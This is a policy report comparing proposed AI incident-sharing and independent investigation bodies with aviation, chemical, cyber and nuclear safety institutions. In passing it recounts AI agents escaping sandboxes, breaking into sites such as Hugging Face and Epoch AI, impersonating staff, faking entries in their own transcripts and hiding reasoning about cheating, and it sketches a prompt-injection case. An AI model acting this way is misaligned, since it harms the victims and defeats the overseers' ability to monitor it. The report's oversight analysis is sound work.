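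A finding like this goes to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which the FAA sits with airlines, manufacturers and unions. CAST's analysts estimate how much each possible fix would reduce the risk of death and how much it would cost. The members then choose a set of fixes by consensus, and each commits to doing its share. For example, an airline might change its training and a manufacturer might alter a warning system. Afterwards, MITRE can check in the pooled data whether the hazard has become less common. Neither SAFE nor the Forum has an equivalent body in which a regulator takes part and members commit to specific changes.

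### How much of the improvement was CAST's?

CAST formed in the late 1990s to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80% in ten years. The FAA puts the fall between 1998 and 2008 at 83%. The measure counts the share of people on board who die in each accident, so a crash that kills half of them counts half as much as one that kills everyone.

The fall was real, but the FAA itself credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with CAST. Crashes into high ground were one of the main causes of death. CAST supported better terrain warning equipment, but a 2000 FAA rule required airlines to install it. CAST also formed soon after an unusually bad year, 1996, when two crashes alone killed 340 people, so some improvement would have been likely anyway. Accident rates also fell in much of the rest of the world over the same period.

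The 83% figure is also hardly any evidence that pooling AI data for mass analysis would work. ASIAS began in 2007, when the decade was almost over, and CAST achieved whatever it did in those years mainly by studying past accidents and incidents. The figure is therefore evidence for getting government and industry to agree on fixes.

Pooled data has also failed to prevent a major accident. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters around that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have seen this pattern in data it had before the crash.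 For pooled data to prevent accidents, someone must be responsible for searching it for particular dangers, and the regulator must be willing to act on the findings, in this case by moving a helicopter route.

### Why raw counts mislead

The 15,214 close encounters occurred over more than 900,000 airline flights at the airport, so they involved fewer than 2 in 100 flights. Whether that rate is high depends on how often close encounters happen elsewhere. AI incident counts are also hard to interpret on their own, and almost nobody publishes the number of runs needed to calculate a rate.

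Take two invented agent systems. Company A's is popular and Company B's is not.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a year | 20 million | 1 million |
| Incidents reported | 60 | 12 |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 3 | 12 |
| Share of its incidents that the company notices | 60% | 20% |
| Incidents that really happened | 100 | 60 |
| Real incidents per million runs | 5 | 60 |

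System B has four times as many reported incidents per run as System A, but a newspaper that compared total reports would call System A five times as dangerous. If Company B's monitoring misses most of its agents' incidents, System B's true rate per run is twelve times System A's. Better monitoring makes a company look worse on both total reports and reports per run, because it finds more incidents.

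Chance also matters when incidents are rare. With 12 reports, System B's underlying annual figure could reasonably be from about 6 to 21. Even at the low end, its reported rate would be higher than System A's. If B had reported only two incidents, the comparison would be nearly useless.

Choosing a denominator for incident rates is difficult. Airlines mostly use departures, because take-off and landing carry much of the risk and a long flight has only one of each. An agent run may last ten seconds or several days, and it may have no tools or full internet access. If Company B's million runs were mostly hacking tests and Company A's were mostly email summaries, B's higher incident rate might not mean its system is less safe. An analyst would have to compare runs of similar length on the same kind of task.

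Developers may regard the number of runs as a trade secret, since it reveals how much business they do. A third party like MITRE could receive the numbers in confidence and tell each company how it compares with the average. Confidentiality is stronger when the exchange has more members. With two members, each could work out the other's rate from the average and its own. With six, a member learns only the average of the other five, although one company with a terrible record might still be easy to guess.

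### What the public databases can and cannot measure

The two best-known public collections have no such numbers. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and sort news stories. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a national reporting hub, said that both depended mainly on media reports, which probably cover a small fraction of incidents. It also criticised the OECD's system for lacking a proper way to classify incidents by type.

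In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The AI Incident Database has taken years to collect somewhat more than a thousand entries of all kinds. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many of the events under investigation may turn out to be trivial, but a researcher using only the public database would plainly miss most of what happened.

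Press coverage is also an unrepresentative sample of incidents. An agent called ROME escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba, and a cloud firewall caught it. Flores writes at CircleID that the team first took the escape for an ordinary security incident and later mentioned it as an anecdote in a long technical paper. The media did not pick it up for months, whereas the attack on Hugging Face became world news within days. A database built from news reports will contain many incidents that involve a famous company, a visible victim or an odd story, and few that engineers mention only briefly in technical papers.

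Journalists' interest also changes over time. After July 2026, reporters started asking every laboratory about escaped agents, which is how Google's case became public. If the number of entries rises in the second half of the year, readers cannot tell from the database how much of the rise comes from more failures, more use of agents, more searching by developers or more reporters covering the subject.

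Despite these problems, the public databases are still useful. They prove that a type of failure can happen, which is enough to justify checking for it. They also let people outside the industry look up a company's record without asking permission, and they preserve records of incidents that companies would prefer to forget. But regulators shouldn't use them to rank companies or to decide whether AI is getting safer.

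### Members only, or open to everyone

Two good arguments support keeping an exchange closed. People speak more freely when they know who is listening, and a description of an unrepaired weakness is dangerous if attackers obtain it, particularly when several companies have the same weakness. For the second reason, the Forum should not publish its collection of jailbreaks.

Closed exchanges also encourage free-riding. A company can benefit from others' warnings without contributing any, and contributing exposes it to legal risk and embarrassment. If every member reasons this way, no one will contribute. Croxton and colleagues suggested that their proposed hub give earlier or fuller access to everyone else's data to contributors who let it share redacted versions of their reports. Those who refused would lose that access.

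Sharing only with contributors is a sensible rule for statistics and detailed case studies, but urgent warnings should go to everyone exposed, including companies that have never joined. If an exchange knew that a common testing tool lets agents out onto the internet, withholding this from a developer that never contributes would harm whichever company or hospital the developer's agents reached next.

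Excluding outsiders is a more lasting problem than free-riding. Accascina points out that AI development happens wherever people have weights and computers, so a lesson shared only among members will not reach many of those who need it, and their failures may eventually affect the members. NASA keeps pilots' reports confidential but lets any pilot read the resulting database. SAFE's draft is closer to this than the Forum's agreement because it anticipates public reports and published controls. However, the company involved could invoke "legal constraints" for nearly any incident that might lead to a lawsuit, and the 30-day public report would then go unpublished. An independent editor would have to decide which constraints were genuine.

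Whoever runs the exchange also decides what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity and which numbers to compare. SAFE was designed for security incidents, so its definition suits break-ins better than other kinds of misbehaviour. The Forum's members chose categories that suit developers. Understaffed regulators will be tempted to adopt whichever scheme already exists.

Accascina's precedent is ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses. It grew out of a 1998 US government paper, and he thinks its international legitimacy didn't match its power until 2016. He wants organisations such as the OECD to help shape SAFE's categories and data formats now, without a veto or access to confidential reports, and countries outside the founding group to take part in the pilot.

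SAFE would lose little by agreeing to his request, but doing so might not change much, because the OECD has no more access to developers' logs than the alliance does. Governments have a stronger bargaining position because they can offer protection from antitrust and liability claims, which an exchange needs most and can't create for itself. Congress could make that protection conditional on published definitions, a count of reports received, and warnings to non-members in danger. The House bill on antitrust would be an obvious place for those conditions.

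## Independent investigation of serious failures

SAFE's draft rules would require a company to publish a factual report within 30 days of an incident, but the company would be writing about its own failure. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack has the same limitation. Outsiders can check such an account only if they can obtain the evidence and choose their own questions. Prosecutors can demand evidence, as Alabama's attorney general did from OpenAI, but their job is to find violations of the law. No American public body has both the job of finding out why an AI system failed and the power to demand the records needed to do so.

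### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Most proposals for an independent body to investigate serious AI failures use the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as their starting point. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s because it might have to criticise the department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The president nominates and the Senate confirms its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

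Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States, so the board doesn't need the airline's consent or a minister's decision to begin. An event counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage, while anyone is aboard for a flight. The operator must notify the board immediately, and must also report certain serious incidents that fall short of an accident, such as a fire in flight. The board handles more than a thousand accidents a year, mostly in small planes, and sends a full team of specialists only to the major ones.

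The operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all relevant records until the NTSB takes custody. It may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people or to protect the wreckage or the public. The NTSB's inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the attorney general concludes, after consulting the board's chair, that someone may have caused the crash deliberately. In that case the FBI takes the lead. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses.

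The NTSB's own staff cannot know every engine and every airline's procedures, so under the party system it invites organisations whose products, employees or activities played a part in the accident to supply technical experts. These are typically the airline, the manufacturer, the engine maker and the unions. The FAA takes part by right. The experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator, with each group covering a subject such as the engines or the crew's performance. A company cannot send a lawyer or an insurer's representative, and it must agree not to release information about the inquiry without permission.

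The board enforces these rules. In January 2011 it removed American Airlines from an inquiry into a runway overrun at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, because the airline's technicians had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing the recorder over. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot software after Tesla published its own version of events. Tesla said it had withdrawn, and the inquiry continued without it. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from its inquiry into a door plug that had blown out of a 737, because Boeing had discussed the inquiry with reporters.

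The parties help collect facts but don't write the analysis. They can submit proposed findings, which the board's staff may ignore. The staff publish a preliminary report after about a month and later open a public docket with the factual evidence. The board's members then vote on the "probable cause" one or two years after the crash, usually at a public meeting if the accident was major.

A finding of probable cause explains an event and does not apportion legal blame. In the case of TWA Flight 514, the board found that the crew had decided to descend too early because unclear air traffic control procedures had led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. Two of the five members dissented. The law separates the board's inquiry from a court's decision about who should pay the victims' families by barring the use of the board's report as evidence in a suit for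 damages over the accident. The investigators' factual reports are generally admissible, so a family can use the recorder data in court but not the board's opinion of what caused the crash.

The weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer, which will later face the families in court, has reason to steer investigators towards pilot error. RAND warned about this conflict in a study the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, and recommended that the board draw more on independent experts. The usual defence is that the parties watch each other. An airline's experts will object if the manufacturer's blame the airline, and the pilots' union will object if both blame the crew. This would work less well for an AI incident inside one company's laboratory, where the developer might be the only party who understood the system. Victims, outside testers and cloud providers could partly counterbalance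 the developer.

### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB can issue recommendations, but it cannot ground an aircraft, change a rule or fine anyone. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt each recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse. The Secretary must give reasons for a refusal, and the exchange is public. Other recipients, such as airlines and manufacturers, have no duty to reply, but the board publishes any replies they send.

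The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have acted on over 80% of them. That is a high rate for a body that can't give orders, but it can make the board look more effective than it is, because it gives a change to a manual the same weight as a costly redesign and doesn't show how long the change took. For example, the board can presumably count its recommendations for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding as successes. It began making them after a crash in Connecticut in 1969, Congress required the systems in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

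The rate also depends on who receives the recommendations. The FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule that binds every airline, and it must explain publicly why if it doesn't. An AI investigator with the same powers would have no comparable regulator to send its recommendations to, at least in the United States.

### The Chemical Safety Board and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Congress has copied the NTSB once before, when it authorised the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990. The CSB, which began work in 1998, investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It has up to five Senate-confirmed members. It can issue subpoenas but cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot admit its conclusions in damages suits. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must respond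 to its recommendations within 180 days.

The CSB's formal design is close to the NTSB's, but in practice it has had less control over its cases. Its budget is about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's, so it investigates a small fraction of the accidents that qualify. It also lacks the NTSB's priority at the scene. After a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people, the CSB complained that criminal investigators had kept its staff out and irreversibly altered the site. When it investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, the rig's owner, Transocean, argued that the board had no jurisdiction and resisted its subpoenas. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the final volumes of its report came out in 2016. A subpoena is much less useful if a company can contest it for four years, and AI models would have changed greatly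 in that time.

The White House's 2026 budget proposed closing the CSB, arguing that it duplicated the work of the two regulators. Congress funded it anyway, as it had when the first Trump administration made similar proposals. The board survived into 2026, but Congress decides its funding every year.

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) had a weaker foundation. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, on the model of the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* recounts. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its part-time members came from federal agencies and private companies. It chose a few large incidents to review and had no subpoena power.

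The board still produced some useful work. In 2024 it published a review of how Chinese hackers had broken into US officials' Microsoft email accounts. It found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company had published a mistaken account of the probable cause. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November 2023 but didn't correct the public version until the following March, after repeated questions. Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily, so an outside inquiry can uncover embarrassing facts without compulsion if the company would rather cooperate than be seen to refuse. But a board without subpoena power can't tell what a cooperative company has left out.

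DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law, with outside members serving two-year terms in a personal capacity, but Congress did not pass it. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council argued that subpoenas would help in complex cases where a company had profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). The same article raised conflicts of interest, since cybersecurity experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

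In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration dismissed all the members of DHS's advisory committees, including the CSRB's, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board never finished that review, and it has apparently had no successor, since members of Congress were proposing a new board in November 2026.

An executive order created the board, so an administration could end it with a memo. A statute gives better but incomplete protection. In May 2025 the president dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The risk is greater for AI because an honest investigation might embarrass companies that the government is promoting, or agencies that use their models.

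### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The closest thing to an outside investigation of an AI incident took place at OpenAI in August 2026, under a private agreement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in some detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

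- **Time.** The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two, and OpenAI invited them back twice.
- **Money.** They took no payment. OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the data, and they used about $400,000 worth.
- **Period.** OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.
- **Scope.** The two sides agreed on seven questions about how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Six resembled questions that METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.
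- **Publication.** The investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. An NTSB investigator would probably have wanted to know early why staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June. That date falls inside the period OpenAI set, but none of the seven questions concerned the staff's decisions. OpenAI engaged other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own inquiry. METR and Redwood did not check that inquiry or see OpenAI's report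 before it came out.

The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, let them question nine researchers, and gave them more data when they asked. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. By the third visit they had about 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning, and they revised the report substantially as a result. The report appeared 28 days after the two sides agreed on the questions, far sooner than a full NTSB report would.

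Critics took the same terms as proof that the inquiry was not independent. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wrote that OpenAI had broad editorial control. The reader argued that a company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement, refuse access next time or stop providing free computing, and that no other industry would call such a report independent.

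The investigation had some independence, although the reader roughly concludes that it had none. The report contains findings that no company would choose to advertise, and its authors stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions apart from those marked in the text. But one marked redaction removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, which could matter a good deal to anyone looking for the root cause. The reader is also right that OpenAI held the power, since it could have removed the investigators, whereas the NTSB can remove a manufacturer from an inquiry and continue without it.

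The extra four days illustrate the problem. They made the report much better, and OpenAI deserves credit for granting them, but it could have refused. The public would then have received a report based on a small set of transcripts that the company had picked, and readers could not have told the difference.

METR does not seem to lack money for this work. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, partly for incident investigations. But it can't buy access. A developer could improve on the August terms by signing an agreement before anything goes wrong. The agreement could let the investigator set the scope, guarantee a minimum period of access, and limit redactions to security, personal data and genuine trade secrets, with a third party to settle disputes. The developer could still decline to renew the agreement.

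Anthropic also agreed to an outside inquiry after disclosing its own models' intrusions. By 23 November, METR had not listed a report on such an inquiry. It had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews usefully assess the company's analysis of its risks, but they don't reconstruct a particular failure. The wait may be innocent, because a proper investigation can take months, and OpenAI's quick one was narrow. But a voluntary inquiry has no statutory deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether it is late.

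### When both sides publish

A company has less control over how an incident is described if the victim also has records and intends to publish them. On 29 July, Hugging Face published its own account of that month's attack, four weeks before OpenAI published one. Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text and did not give the exact prompt its staff had used, as Forlini noted.

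A smaller incident in October produced a more deliberate version of this. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they went back to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published post-mortems on 13 November, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026).

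Trajectory Labs described its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. A root-cause investigation should find this kind of detail, which a company's lawyers might delete. Epoch proposed that testers should, at a minimum, get informed consent beforehand, monitor actively during the test, and report fully afterwards.

Neely, a technology adviser, argues that both accounts stayed honest because each side was certain the other would publish. This is plausible, and this form of discipline takes little effort and needs no statute. But it depends on a victim that can interpret what happened. Epoch could because it studies AI, whereas the Philadelphia police and Services Australia could not. Both organisations in the October case also benefited from looking open, as Neely concedes, and neither had suffered a loss worth suing over.

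Even two honest accounts may leave the cause unexplained, since only the developer's records can show why an agent wanted to get in.

### What an AI investigator needs

METR published its list of requirements on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list. The investigators did not get everything on it.

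| METR's requirement | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents; not the internal model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
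| Assessment of the planned repairs | None; also out of scope |

Transcripts, the equivalent of a flight recorder, are not enough by themselves to explain an agent's failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools available and the information the agent meets while working. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. An investigator therefore needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the tools.

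An agent might read a malicious web page and then send a customer's data to a stranger. The log would show that the agent followed the page's instructions, and an investigator who looked no further might recommend blocking the page. But the failure could also have happened because the developer's software didn't filter the page's contents, or because training had made the agent too ready to follow instructions from any source. Each explanation leads to a different fix, often by a different company.

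Investigators also have to attribute each action to a particular agent. This was laborious at OpenAI, where many agents were acting at once and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times. To check their coverage, they took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and tried to find the action that produced each one. From this they judged that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If each action had been logged with a reliable timestamp and the identity of its agent and run, the investigators could have spent the days this work took on studying the causes instead.

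None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the evidence. The first of Anthropic's stray visa forms may have gone unnoticed for up to 161 days, so requiring developers to keep logs of risky runs for a year would leave some margin. After an incident, they should also save an exact copy of the model, its instructions, the test environment and the network records, as an airline must preserve wreckage.

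Several bills in Congress would provide part of what independent investigations need. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to preserve forensic records for investigation and to make sure they can shut models down, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines that include keeping tamper-proof logs of agents' actions.

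Giving all this to outsiders carries risks. Transcripts can contain customers' secrets, and a copy of a frontier model is among the most valuable things a company owns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An investigator holding the internal records of several developers would be a more attractive target. It therefore makes sense for outsiders to work on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, provided that they can check what the developer shows them.

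### Harder than an aircraft, and easier

A crashed aircraft usually leaves a broken part, a wrong setting or a conversation that investigators can examine, but a model that misbehaves may be working as its training shaped it to, with nothing visibly broken. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a fault that millions of users could reproduce at will. Yet Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought several training changes, each harmless by itself, might have combined to produce the effect.

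An agent's behaviour in an incident may not repeat. Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can act differently when given the same task again. It may also have reacted to a website that has since changed. At OpenAI, the agents reacted to each other, so rerunning one of them alone would not recreate those interactions.

Investigators also can't fully trust the records, because an AI agent, unlike an aeroplane, may falsify them. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of its motives, but developers can make it less reliable through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide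 the bad behaviour. On 6 October METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring and logging tools as security-critical systems. This would mean storing logs where the agents can't reach them.

The volume of evidence is another difficulty. The OpenAI investigators had about 70 transcripts per researcher per day on site, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to let AI agents do most of the reading, and these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no sign of lying but weren't confident that they would have detected it. A future inquiry should use at least one model from another developer, which would be easy if the companies allowed it.

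However, an investigator with a copy of the model can run controlled experiments, which accident investigators in other fields rarely can. Nobody can repeat a plane crash with the same aircraft and crew, but an AI investigator can come close to repeating a failure by restarting the agent from a saved point in its transcript many times and counting how often it misbehaves. The investigator can then change one thing, such as making the task possible or removing the messages from other agents, and count again.

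The rarer a behaviour is, the more runs an investigator needs to reproduce it. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour takes about 150 runs if it occurs once in 50 runs, and about 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000, which could be expensive if each run lasts days. A few clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that a repair has worked. The model might also recognise the reconstruction as a test and behave better than it did in the original incident.

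Testing theories about training is harder still. METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. Repeating a frontier model's full training would cost far too much, so investigators would have to repeat only a late stage or use a smaller model, and hope that the result carried over.

Investigators in the Hugging Face case were largely unable to take advantage of copying, because they could not run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting such a model is a reasonable precaution, but the LessWrong reader saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's researchers away from it permanently, and it's hard to think of one. They could study it in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Without running the model, nobody can test whether the company's explanation of its behaviour is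 correct.

### The bills for a federal board

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board much like the NTSB, with the same rules on the number, appointment, terms and party balance of its members. The board could subpoena witnesses but would not assign fault or liability.

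| Body | What starts an inquiry | Power to get evidence | Who leads it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Any civil aircraft accident | Subpoena and custody of the wreckage | Five confirmed members | Public docket, report and recommendations |
| CSB | A chemical release with serious harm, though it investigates few | Subpoena | Up to five confirmed members | Public report and recommendations |
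| CSRB (disbanded 2025) | Selection of a major cyber incident | Voluntary cooperation | Part-time officials and private experts | Public reports |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agreement with the company | What the company provided | Three researchers | Public report, subject to the company's redactions |
| Markey's proposed board | AI-led hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure; certain near misses | Subpoena | Five confirmed members | "A full accounting", in Markey's words |

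The trigger for an investigation is the weakest part. Among the 2026 cases, the Medicare portal belonged to a foreign government. The visa forms went to a US federal website, but filling in a public form is not really hacking. The false police tip would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face would count only if the company were critical infrastructure, which could be argued because the US government treats information technology as a critical sector. The board could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain. That might be an easier way to investigate the Hugging Face attack, because so many developers get models and data from the company.

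The bill covers near misses, specifically "narrowly averted" unauthorised hacks by agents. This coverage is broader than that of California's reporting law. But it would help only if the board heard about these near misses, and the board cannot use a subpoena to investigate an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. The board would therefore also need a reporting duty. A duty triggered when an agent leaves its authorised environment would fit the recent cases better than one that depends on whose system the agent entered.

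The board's planned staff of engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts would be well suited to investigating how an agent got into a network. To explain why the agent tried, the board would also need people who understand how developers train models. Most of these people work or have worked for the companies under investigation, so the board would face the same problem with conflicts of interest as the CSRB, with fewer experts to choose from. The NTSB uses company experts to establish the facts but keeps them out of the analysis, which seems better than excluding them entirely.

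Markey complains that the public has learned the details of AI incidents "piecemeal". Without a deadline, a board under political pressure could withhold a report for years. The law should require a preliminary account within about a month and a final report with only dangerous technical details removed. It should also bar the use of the board's conclusions in damages suits. Markey's bill would have the board decline to assign liability, but a plaintiff could still quote its explanation in court.

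A second, bipartisan bill followed in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, links it to a series of technology outages and reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. The words "review board" recall the CSRB. If the new board, like the CSRB, had to rely on voluntary cooperation and part-time members, it could produce good reports when companies were willing to cooperate and little when they weren't. Support from both parties gives the bill a better chance of passing than Markey's, and Congress could give a weaker board subpoena power later. But Congress might also decide that it had already dealt with the problem.

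Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), House Democrats signalled on 2 December that they would investigate AI companies over the hacks and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Congressional committees can issue their own subpoenas, so they could get answers before any board exists. However, the questioning would take place in front of cameras, where a company's engineers are unlikely to explain their mistakes freely.

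## Peer review by an industry body beside a regulator

American nuclear utilities inspect each other's plants while the plants are running normally, without waiting for something to go wrong. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private nonprofit that they founded, fund and govern. INPO cannot fine anybody or close a plant, yet every US utility with a reactor belongs to it and generally does what it asks.

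*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary industry initiatives can serve an important function in governing frontier AI. Whether AI developers could copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on why it works, which is in large part due to factors outside INPO.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, essentially the same failure had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a supervisor worked out the cause in time to prevent any damage. Nobody told the rest of the industry, as the engineer Jack Devanney recounts in an opinion piece on nuclear regulation. The same thing had happened in aviation after United's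 near miss at Dulles. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and two months later, in December 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### How an evaluation works

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO in detail because the commission was considering it as a model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

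An INPO evaluation team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are industry staff on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, a week writing its report, and perhaps another week going through it with INPO's president. On site, the inspectors look at maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant investigates its own mistakes. They watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, observe a real start-up or shutdown. INPO avoids checklists because they encourage staff to tick boxes.

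The plant must respond in writing to each weakness, and the next team checks whether it has done what it promised. INPO gives poor performers extra attention and may arrange for other utilities to lend them staff. It posts useful lessons on a members-only website, without naming the plant. INPO also evaluates utilities' training programmes, and a separate accrediting board can approve a programme, put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

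INPO pays industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Government agencies find this difficult. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

### Grades, chief executives and insurance

INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1, 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 means the problems are serious enough to shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

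At INPO's annual conference, its president tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain it there. At the dinner for all guests, INPO announces only the sites that got a 1. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*) that when INPO's CEO calls, you call back immediately. He also said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

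The grades also affect utilities' insurance premiums. Plant owners insure their property and outage losses through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges sites with better grades less. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's offices but cannot take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission reported that no utility had ever tried, and that the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of one that did.

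### The agreement with the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. It has had written agreements with INPO since at least 1981. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) sets out who has access to which information, and the two organisations renewed it in 2013. Neither can enforce the agreement against the other, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its legal duties require.

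| Information | What the NRC gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on plants and training programmes | Staff may read them at the plant or at INPO's offices | Nothing |
| INPO's notices about significant events | Copies for internal use | Nothing from INPO, though the NRC publishes its own notices |
| Plant performance data | Selected data, mostly on request | Radiation exposure at each plant and industry-wide results |
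| Meetings between the two bodies | Takes part | Brief minutes |

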